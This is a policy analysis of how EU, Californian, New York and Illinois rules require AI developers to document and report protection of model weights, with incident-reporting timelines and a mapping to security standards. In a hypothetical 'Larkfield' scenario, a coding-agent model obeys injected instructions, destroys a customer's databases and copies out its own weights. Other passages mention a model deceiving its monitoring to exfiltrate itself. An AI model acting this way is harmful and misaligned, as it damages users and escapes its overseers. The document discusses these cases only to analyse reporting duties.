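Providers must describe the limitations of safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Measure 7.3(3) doesn't require this for security measures. The AI Office can't judge whether defences meet a goal without knowing where they fall short. The difference has some justification, because a list of weak points would be valuable to a thief, but a provider can admit a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. For example, disclosing that 40 of its 2,000 servers do not yet support confidential computing would help a regulator much more than an intruder.

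Measure 7.4 requires a provider to include outside security reviews, as far as "existing" confidentiality obligations allow. The reviewers keep control over publication, and including their report does not imply that the provider agrees with it. Larkfield negotiates its own contracts with reviewers, so it could agree to a confidentiality clause that keeps a critical report from the AI Office. It could just as easily include a clause that permits sharing the report, and the AI Office would have reason to ask why a provider had not done so.

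If no outside evaluator tested a model's capabilities, the provider must justify this in the Model Report, but it doesn't have to explain the lack of an outside security review.

### When the Model Report is late or out of date

The AI Office should receive the Model Report by the time the provider places the model on the market. If the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the provider's reasons for considering the risks acceptable (Measure 7.2) and any information about important changes in the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5). It need not contain the four security items or any outside security review.

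A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office learns which attackers the provider intends to stop. The practical effect is probably small, because the AI Office already has the Framework and can demand information under the Act, and a provider would struggle to argue that the risks are acceptable without mentioning theft.

There is a bigger gap in the months before release, because the Model Report is due only at release. During training, the AI Office has only the Framework's general description. If the provider never places the model on the market, it never has to submit a Model Report.

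After release, the provider must update the report when it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined its case for the risks being acceptable. The Code's examples include new capabilities, serious incidents and near misses. They do not include weaker security, although that is one of the listed reasons for reviewing the Framework. Measure 7.2 requires Larkfield to state the conditions under which its case would fail, so it can close this gap by including "we no longer meet our Security Goal" among them.

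A provider must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip this update if it will release a more capable model within a month, if the existing model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe, or if the existing model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed. Affordances are, roughly, what a model's tools and surroundings let it do. Under this wording, Larkfield could move its weights to a new data centre with a different landlord and send no six-monthly update. The AI Office might object that the Code lists poor infrastructure security under "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources", but that heading does not make clear whether security is an affordance or one of the other sources.

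### Records kept for the AI Office

Measure 10.1 requires providers to keep detailed descriptions ready in case the AI Office asks for them. The descriptions cover the model's architecture, how it fits into AI systems, the tests run on it, and the safety measures. The list omits security measures, probably because it resembles Annex XI of the Act, which doesn't mention the security of model weights either.

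A more general clause covers security. Providers must "keep track of" the processes, measures and key decisions in their management of systemic risk, which includes security measures under the Code's glossary. They must also record why they chose a particular best practice or newer method if they rely on it to follow the Code. They need not collect this information in one place until the AI Office asks for it.

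One reason to leave the records scattered is that an intruder can't steal a complete description of the defences if nobody has written one. But a provider may then discover only after a request arrives that a log has been overwritten or that the engineer who made a decision has left. Larkfield could keep an index that gives the location and owner of each record without copying its contents.

The retention period for these security records is also unclear. The Code requires providers to keep "documentation" for at least ten years after placing the model on the market, but this requirement appears between the list of detailed descriptions and the general clause, so it may apply only to the list. A cautious provider would also keep its main security records for ten years, though keeping every door-access log that long would be excessive.

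### Public summaries

Under Measure 10.2, the provider makes the initial judgment on whether systemic risk makes a public summary of its Framework or Model Report necessary. The measure sets no deadline. The provider need not publish a summary of a Model Report if the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe, or of its Framework if all its models meet this condition.

The summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the security measures. The Code does not specifically require the summary to include the Security Goal, but readers can't judge the measures without it. Publishing that a company defends itself against ten professional attackers with EUR 1 million would seldom help a criminal. A company whose goal excludes state attackers has a better reason not to publish it, because doing so would tell foreign intelligence services that the company has not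 prepared for them.

### What providers may withhold

| Document | Readers | What the provider may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | AI Office | Nothing |
| Model Report | AI Office | What national security laws require it to redact |
| Outside security reviews | AI Office, with the Model Report | What existing confidentiality obligations protect |
| Records under Measure 10.1 | AI Office, on request | The measure has no rule on redaction |
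| Incident reports | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | What other EU law requires it to redact |
| Public summaries | Anyone | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

The exception for Model Reports covers any national security law that binds the provider, not just European law. An American company that protects some of its servers under a classified government contract could redact the details of that protection. In incident reports, providers may redact only what EU law requires them to, such as victims' personal data.

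The Code makes no exception for trade secrets in the Framework or the Model Report, given the confidentiality rules of Article 78. It also lets the Office specify a secure channel for Model Reports, which would be safer than email.

Smaller companies may include less detail in their Model Reports, to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary. This applies to small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff, and to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750. Both must also stay below limits on turnover or assets. A young company with few sales could therefore qualify even if it trained a large model with investors' money.

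The relief is narrow, since a small company must still cover all four security items, implement the same measures and meet the same deadlines. Samwald and colleagues mention in the Code's introductory principles that smaller firms "may be exempted from some reporting commitments", but the measures on Model Reports and incidents contain no full exemption. This seems right for security, since a thief gains as much from a stolen model whether the company has 100 people or 10,000.

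### Incident reports

When something goes seriously wrong, Measure 9.3 sets the deadline for the first report according to the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

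The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be well after it discovers the breach. A provider must also report, even without proof, if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm.

The first report gives the incident's dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, and the evidence of the model's part in the incident. It also states what the provider has done or will do, and what the provider recommends the authorities do. If the provider doesn't yet know something, it must record that. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as earlier near misses.

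The Commission issued a form with matching fields in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the form has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so a provider should write this at the top.

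After OpenAI filed an incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over, a Commission spokesperson told reporters that such reports must be "quite precise and accurate" about the planned measures (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). For example, "We have improved our monitoring" would probably not be enough, but "Since 3 May, our servers have blocked any outgoing transfer above 10 gigabytes" gives the AI Office something to check.

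Providers investigate their own incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation. It recommends one for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, along with rules on which data developers must preserve.

The second recommendation would fix a practical weakness. Providers must keep the information they gather on an incident for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later. But the Code sets no minimum period for keeping the ordinary logs that this information would come from. If Larkfield's key server overwrites its log every 30 days and Larkfield discovers a break-in after 60 days, the log entries from the break-in are already gone.

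### A calendar for one model

Suppose Larkfield learns on 11 January 2027 that its training run will pass 10^25 operations. It releases the model in April and improves it over the summer. In November, it discovers that an intruder had hidden instructions in a file that the model read while working as a coding agent. The model followed them, destroyed a customer's databases and copied its own weights to an outside server. In the table, this counts as a serious incident, and Larkfield always uses the full time allowed.

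| Date | What Larkfield does | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2027 | Notifies the Commission | Two weeks |
| 22 February | Confirms its Framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| 1 March | Gives the AI Office the Framework | Five business days |
| 12 April | Releases the model and delivers the Model Report, or an interim report | By release |
| 3 May | Delivers the full Model Report, if it sent an interim one | 15 business days |
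| 12 October | Delivers an updated Model Report | Six months |
| 10 November | Discovers the breach and the model's part in it | |
| 15 November | Sends the first incident report | Five days |
| 13 December | Sends an intermediate report | Four weeks |
| 10 January 2028 | Sends another intermediate report | Four weeks |
| 24 January | Completes its corrective measures | No fixed limit |
| 24 March | Sends the final incident report | 60 days after resolution |

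The incident deadlines are in calendar days, so Larkfield has to write its first report over a weekend. The breach also gives Larkfield reason to review its Framework and update the Model Report before the next scheduled dates. Under the Code, the Model Report update is due within "a reasonable amount of time", and the AI Office must receive it within five business days of confirmation.

Larkfield largely controls the last deadline because it decides when the incident is "resolved". The glossary requires corrective measures that repair the harm "if possible" and reduce the related systemic risks, so an incident can count as resolved while a thief still has the weights.

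Larkfield must keep its final report and the material dated that day until at least 24 March 2033. It must keep the detailed descriptions required by Measure 10.1 until at least 12 April 2037.

### When an outsider steals the weights

Now suppose the model played no part in the theft. A criminal gang got into Larkfield's servers with a stolen password and copied the weights, but nobody has used them so far. It is unclear whether Larkfield has to report this as a serious incident.

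One argument for reporting is that the five-day deadline expressly covers "the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The European Commission's glossary defines this as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself "and/or an unauthorised actor", and the gang is plainly an unauthorised actor. Reporting would also serve the Code's purpose, since a regulator trying to reduce systemic risk would want to know that criminals have a dangerous model.

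However, the deadline applies only if the model's "involvement", directly or indirectly, "led to" the breach. The gang took Larkfield's model, but the model played no part in how they got in. The words "unauthorised actor" would still have a purpose on this reading, because they would cover an outsider who tricks a model into sending out its own weights, as in the calendar.

The Act's definition creates a further difficulty, because the Code gives it precedence over any competing interpretation. Under the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four results:

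- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A cybersecurity breach is not on this list, so it counts only if it leads to one of these harms. Recital 115 also supports this narrower reading. In the European Commission's text, the reporting duty arises when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", while model theft appears separately, as something cybersecurity should prevent.

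Larkfield's loss might count as serious harm to property. The definition doesn't require the property to belong to someone else, and weights that were expensive to train lose value once a rival has them. But the gang left the original file undamaged, and it is debatable whether copying secret information harms property. The harm must also come from an incident of an AI system. The Act does not define "incident", so a break-in to the servers that run a chatbot could perhaps qualify. It would be harder to argue that a theft from a backup store does, because no AI system need be running there. If the gang also took customers' conversations, Larkfield might have to report that under data protection rules, but it would still be unclear whether the Act required it to report the theft of the weights.

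It is also unclear whether providers must report the theft of an unreleased model, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts disagree about how this exemption applies when a model under test affects real systems. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reads the exemption as covering such testing and ties the reporting duty to market access. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The Code asks providers to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, but it is voluntary and can't remove an exemption from the Act.

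Official guidance has not settled these questions. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) covers high-risk AI systems but not the duty for general-purpose models. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the law is also not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

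On the wording alone, Larkfield has the better argument that it need not report the theft as a serious incident. This would be a bad result, because if the gang later used the model to shut down a hospital, the harm could make the incident reportable, but the AI Office would have lost the chance to warn anyone. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the law should require companies to report model theft even if it has caused no harm. They write mainly about American state laws, but their argument applies equally well to the EU.

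The AI Office should still learn of the theft, but more slowly, through an update to the Model Report. The Code lists a near miss as a reason for an update, and its definition covers a theft that could lead to a serious incident but has not yet done so. The theft also undermines Larkfield's case that the risks are acceptable, and the update must explain what changed and why. But the deadline for the update is "a reasonable amount of time", which could mean weeks, and the gang could sell or use the weights in that time.

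Larkfield would do better to report the theft within five days. Under the Code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", though act legal cautions that it remains to be seen whether this principle will hold in practice. Even if Larkfield did not report in time, it would have to disclose the theft in its updated Model Report, and would then also have to explain the delay.

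## Disclosure and audit duties in United States law

Three American states require the largest developers (the laws' term for providers) to describe their security to the public, whereas the EU Code has providers describe it mainly to a regulator, in confidence. California passed the first of these laws in 2025, and New York and Illinois copied most of its wording in 2026. All three laws contain the same single clause on protecting model weights, so they differ mainly in how much detail they require and who checks it.

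### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can cross California's threshold by further training an existing model.

Most of the duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains a frontier model and, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company with revenues of $200 million that used investors' money to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations would have to publish a short report on the model and report certain incidents, but it would not have to write anything about security. The Legislature wanted to spare smaller companies "behind the frontier", but a company like this might not be behind it. California's Department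 of Technology must review the thresholds every year from 2027 and recommend changes.

A large developer must write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches ten topics. The seventh is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. The clause doesn't specify which attackers to stop or which measures to use. It also doesn't mention training data, research code or data centres, so a developer has to discuss them only as far as the security of the weights depends on them. Data poisoning probably falls outside the clause, because the attacker never accesses the weights.

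SB 53 does not define "unreleased". The better reading is that weights remain unreleased until outsiders can download them, because the word describes the weights, and a thief gains as much by copying them after a chatbot's launch as before it. A developer could instead read the word as covering only models it has not yet launched, which would leave out the weights of a chatbot already in public use.

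California's law is clearer than the AI Act about models that a company uses only internally. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, whether or not it sells the model, and one of the ten topics in the framework is the risk from internal use. A large developer therefore can't leave its most capable model out of the framework just because only its own staff use it.

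The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the removed text for five years. Readers can therefore usually tell that something is missing, which the Code does not guarantee for its public summaries.

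SB 53 does not require developers to send their unredacted frameworks to any state official. The California Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and regular summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Attorney General could presumably demand the redacted text in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

The grounds for a penalty under SB 53 include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about the framework, and not following the framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not specify how to count violations. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents. A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith is not a violation.

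The Attorney General may also hear of a violation from the company's staff. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of serious incidents and report a violation. For example, a security engineer can tell the Attorney General if her company's framework promises access reviews every six months and nobody has done one.

### When a theft becomes reportable

All three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Larkfield would therefore clearly have nothing to report under the state laws if a criminal gang had copied its weights but not yet used them, although it was debatable whether it would have to report this to the AI Office.

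A theft could also be reportable under other branches of the definition. One covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of several things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If the stolen model caused $2 billion of damage largely on its own, Larkfield would have to report it, but it might not have to if the gang closely directed the attack and nobody was hurt. A fall in Larkfield's share price would not count as property damage.

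The reporting duty also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If nobody was hurt, Larkfield might therefore have to report a model that tricked its monitoring system and copied out its own weights, but not a burglar's theft of the same weights.

California gives developers 15 days from the discovery of an incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. In all three states, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24-hour deadline doesn't apply to a theft that has hurt nobody, because it is not yet a critical safety incident.

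The injury requirement defeats much of the purpose of reporting, because a developer can't monitor a stolen copy and may never learn that it helped injure someone. Arnold and Llerena's proposal that companies report thefts before any harm occurs would fix this. New York may be able to adopt it without a new law, because its regulator can consider additional reporting requirements. California's yearly review of definitions covers only which models and companies the law applies to, so the Legislature would probably have to adopt the proposal itself.

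### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). It replaced a version from 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts and sets lower fines than first proposed.

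New York's law uses the same thresholds, ten topics and grounds for redaction as California's. The main difference is that California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to "describe in detail" how it "handles" each one. A framework that states only "we restrict access to model weights" might satisfy California's law, but New York's Attorney General could argue that it gives no detail and so does not comply. New York's law does not define "in detail", so the regulator or a court will have to decide how much is enough.

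New York's stricter wording could improve the frameworks that readers elsewhere see. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three state laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. A company that wants to publish a single framework would have to write it to meet New York's requirements.

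New York's regulator is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the large developers fund it. These developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and contacts. The office may write rules to carry out the Act, including one that requires developers to send it their frameworks. Such a rule would add little unless it covered the redacted passages, since the rest is already public. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

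### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became law on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers need not publish a framework or commission an audit until 2028. The framework must cover the same ten topics, in California's looser wording. Illinois adds a yearly audit by an outside firm.

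The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the part of the Act that covers frameworks, reports on new models, summaries of internal risk, false statements and redactions. Because that part requires a developer to follow its own framework, the auditor must also check the security practices described in the framework. The audit does not cover incident reporting, which is in a separate part of the Act.

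The audit report must give:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed and the people involved
- any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them

The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results.

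How much the audit reveals about security depends on how specific the framework is. If Larkfield promises in its framework to check every six months who can read the weights, the auditor can ask for the dated lists. If it promises only to "limit access", the auditor can confirm little more than that some limit exists. The Act does not require the auditor to assess whether Larkfield's measures would stop a criminal gang or any other attacker. The assessment of internal controls may still show that the security programme is weak, for instance because nobody senior is responsible for it.

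The Act requires the audit firm to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but it doesn't specifically require expertise in cybersecurity. A firm could therefore be well qualified to review tests of a model's knowledge of biology but poorly qualified to review how a company stores its encryption keys.

Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the results. This test is looser than the Code's test for outside security reviewers, so a small firm that earns most of its income from one developer might pass it.

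The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted framework. The developer can impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents at the developer's premises, banning copies, and restricting note-taking. These precautions make sense for documents that would help a thief, but an auditor without notes will find it harder to write a detailed report or defend its conclusions later.

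The developer receives the full report. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The two offices may ask for access to the report, but also "with redactions". No provision entitles them to an unredacted copy, but the Act exempts any they hold from public records requests, so the legislators seem to have expected that officials might obtain one.

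The audit's biggest weakness is that Larkfield could withhold the most important finding from the state. If the auditor found that Larkfield protects its weights badly, Larkfield could redact that finding, because cybersecurity is one of the permitted grounds for redaction. Redacting the overall conclusion on compliance would be much harder to justify, because an attacker would learn very little from a bare "no". The Attorney General could use that "no" as a reason to investigate. Illinois has the same maximum penalties as New York, and failing to commission an audit is itself a violation.

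### The state laws beside the EU rules

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU (Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets covered | Unreleased weights | Unreleased weights | Unreleased weights | The model and its physical infrastructure; the Code adds a check of training data |
| Level of detail | How the developer "approaches" security | "In detail", how the developer "handles" security | As in California | Which attackers the provider means to stop, every measure in place, and how the measures stop them |
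| Audience | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions; the auditor sees the full text | The AI Office, almost without redactions; the public gets a summary only if necessary |
| Use of standards | Developer describes how it incorporates them | As in California, but in detail | As in California | Provider reports how far it follows them; a harmonised standard would bring a presumption of compliance |
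| Audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 | Outside security reviews in some cases |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is 0.005% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum is 3%, or 600 times as much. The California fine would cost such a company less than many of the security measures it might skip. The company would probably worry more about publicity from a lawsuit than about the fine.

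United States law gives the public more information than EU law does, because a large developer in California must publish its framework whether or not publication is considered necessary. The AI Office can compare this public framework with the Model Report it receives in confidence and ask the company about any differences. A company that signs the Code could also write one framework to meet both sets of requirements, sending the full text to the AI Office and publishing a redacted version in the United States.

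### The federal position

No federal law yet requires developers to document how they protect their weights. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 is about what models can do (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, in which the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". It also told agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

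Under this framework, a developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk apply to this access, but the order contains no request for the developer to describe its own security. The order also bars the government from using this part to require licensing or approval of new models.

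Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. The bill would require developers to let the NSA evaluate powerful models before release, to assess how they could be used in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological or radiological weapons. As Mills describes the bill, these evaluations would show the government how dangerous a model is, but not how well the developer protects it.

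Other proposals come closer to security documentation. Cybersecurity Dive describes a bill that would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the measures that protect model weights. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill requiring large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That bill could create a nationwide requirement similar to the Illinois audit, depending on what its audits cover.

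The same two representatives have also drafted the Great American AI Act, which would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws, while giving the federal government power to block unsafe models. The effect on security documentation would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress required full security audits instead, the public might learn less but model weights could be better protected, whereas requiring only tests of capabilities would end the duty to describe security.

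The White House has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. According to Mills, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold federal funding from some states. The Justice Department has since joined the AI company xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes. That law dealt with a different subject from the three frontier laws, and an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so developers still have to comply with California's.

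California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own incident reporting. Illinois would accept it in place of compliance with its entire Act, but only if the federal rule also requires comparable independent audits.

### Accountability and vague wording

The case for published frameworks is that they turn a company's promises into legal duties. Before SB 53, a developer could announce strong security for its weights and quietly drop the plan when it became expensive. Now it has to follow its published framework or publish any change with a reason. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

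*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, argues that California trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the technical expertise, while public bodies check their claims. For the security of weights, the checking is so far weaker than the disclosure, because California has no audit duty and no official who routinely reads the unredacted text. The report treats the level of detail in frameworks as an open question and recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

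Critics object that developers write their own rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) compares AI with nuclear facilities, for which the government defines hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. It proposes a similar scale for AI, with independent examiners working inside the companies, so a company couldn't reduce its obligations by promising less.

Under the state laws, a developer can face more legal risk for writing a specific framework than a vague one. Suppose one developer writes that at most 50 people can read its weights, and another writes that it "limits access to authorised personnel". If each gives access to 60 people, only the first has broken its framework and risks a penalty. The duty to justify changes gives lawyers a further reason to leave the number out, because a company that publishes it must explain itself in public if it later raises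 or deletes it. The Code creates a similar incentive, but the AI Office can reject a vague document, whereas no official in California has to approve a framework.

Vague wording carries some risk for a developer. New York can penalise a framework that lacks detail, and a company that claims "industry-leading security" while protecting its weights poorly may be making a misleading statement in any of the three states. But these rules mainly deter the emptiest and most boastful descriptions, and give companies little reason to publish specific promises that an auditor could test.

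On balance, the supporters are right that a published promise is worth enforcing, but it must be specific enough to break, and the critics are right that the wording doesn't ensure this. One way to make a promise specific is to name a published security standard and the systems it applies to, which would give an auditor a list of requirements to test. The first of the ten topics already covers how a developer incorporates national and international standards. Outside New York, though, a developer could probably address it by saying that it "considers relevant standards where appropriate".

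## How the requirements map onto general cybersecurity standards

Companies that sell software to banks, hospitals or governments usually follow a published security standard because their customers ask for one. A model provider will therefore often have certificates, audit reports and written policies before it starts writing for the AI Office, and it can use much of this material in its Model Report. But none of the common standards covers everything in the Code, and a certificate may not cover the computers on which a company trains its models.

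### What the Code says about standards

One of the Code's principles states that providers "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that these cover the chapter's provisions. The principle names no standard, and a standard helps only with the measures it covers. For example, a provider that relies on a standard covering only background checks still has to explain how it protects the weights while a model is running.

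The rule on Model Reports is broader because it requires a provider to report how far its measures align with international standards "or other relevant guidance". Many of the best-known security documents come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency. These documents may not count as international standards, but they are clearly relevant guidance, so a provider can always report how far it follows them. It is less certain that a provider can rely on them.

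Providers get a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only by following a harmonised standard, not a general cybersecurity one. European standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known international security standard, but that alone does not make it a harmonised standard under the Act.

### What each standard produces

| Standard | What it is | What a provider can show |
|---|---|---|
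| ISO/IEC 27001 | Requirements for managing security | A certificate for a stated scope, and a list of the measures it chose |
| NIST SP 800-53 | A catalogue of measures | A plan stating which measures it uses and how |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | A list of outcomes | Its present results beside its targets |
| NIST SP 800-171 and 800-172 | Requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information | An assessment by its own staff or, for some defence contracts, by outsiders |
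| SOC 2 | A type of audit | An auditor's report |

ISO/IEC 27001, whose current edition dates from 2022, deals with how a company manages its security. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* lists the main steps. The company defines which parts of its business the management system covers, assesses the risks there and plans how to treat them. It compares its chosen measures with the 93 in the standard's Annex A and writes a Statement of Applicability that gives its reasons for using or omitting each one. A certification body then checks that the company follows this process. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. A regulator will learn more from the Statement of Applicability than from the certificate, which is usually a page or two long and doesn't describe the measures.

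NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) sorts its measures into 20 families, from access control to supply chains. In the current release, 5.2.0, NIST (2025) focused on making software updates more secure and reliable. Many entries contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. One, for example, calls for attempts to get past a building's physical security at an "organization-defined frequency". A company that does this every month and one that does it every ten years could both say they follow the entry. Good documentation therefore includes what the company put in each blank.

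The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (version 2.0, February 2024) is more general. It lists outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For example, one outcome is that the company verifies the identity of its users, services and hardware, but the company decides how. NIST doesn't issue certificates for the framework. A provider might use it as a table of contents for its security documents, to check that it hasn't forgotten a subject such as recovery from an attack. In its 2024 report, RAND labelled each group of security measures with a category from version 1.1. NIST has since renamed or merged several of those categories, so a provider that copies RAND's labels should update them.

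SP 800-171 applies to companies that hold sensitive but unclassified information for the US government. NIST based it on SP 800-53 and left out the requirements that concern only federal agencies. The current version, Revision 3, dates from May 2024. It is designed to keep information confidential, so it is more useful against theft of model weights than against tampering with them. SP 800-172, first published in 2021, adds stronger measures against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers who keep trying for months or years. A provider's own weights are not government information, so the provider would normally follow either document by choice.

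SOC 2 is an audit that American accountants developed for companies that handle other companies' data. The audited company describes its system and its security measures, and an independent accountant gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers whether the measures were suitably designed on a certain date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures. Those results make a Type 2 report stronger evidence than an ISO certificate. Companies usually share these reports only under a confidentiality agreement, which would have to allow disclosure to the AI Office.

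### Matching the Code's measures to the standards

The table below matches nine of the Code's 25 measures with the closest entries in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 and in SP 800-53. The fourth column lists what a company with an ISO certificate would typically have on file.

| The Code's measure | Annex A | SP 800-53 | Evidence already on file | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong login | 5.16, 5.17, 8.5 | IA-2, IA-3, IA-5 | Login rules and system settings | Proof that the rules apply to every account that can reach the weights |
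| Register of weight copies | 5.9 | CM-8, CM-12 | A list of devices and important information | An entry for each copy, and searches for unregistered ones |
| Encryption | 8.24 | SC-8, SC-12, SC-13, SC-28 | An encryption policy and rules for handling keys | Proof of 256-bit security in storage and on every network link |
| Confidential computing | No direct match | SC-39 and SC-49, in part | Usually nothing | The list of approved programs, the key server's log, and the share of servers covered |
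| Background checks | 6.1 | PS-3 | A policy and records for new staff | A check for each person with access, including contractors |
| Access review every six months | 5.18 | AC-2, AC-6(7) | Dated reviews, often yearly | The six-month interval, and a review of programs as well as people |
| Limits on outgoing data | 8.12 | SC-7(10) | Settings of tools that detect leaks | A cap based on the size of the weights |
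| Check of training data | No direct match | SI-7 and SR-4, in part | Records of changes to important files | A search for poisoned data that was already there on arrival |
| Red-teaming | 5.35 and 8.8, in part | CA-8, CA-8(2) | Test reports, often on the public product | An attempt to steal the weights, by testers as strong as the attackers in the Security Goal |

The standards best match the Code's requirements for measures any careful company would take, such as vetting new employees, and match least well on confidential computing and training data. Even where the match is good, the provider usually has more work to do, because the standards were not written with model weights in mind.

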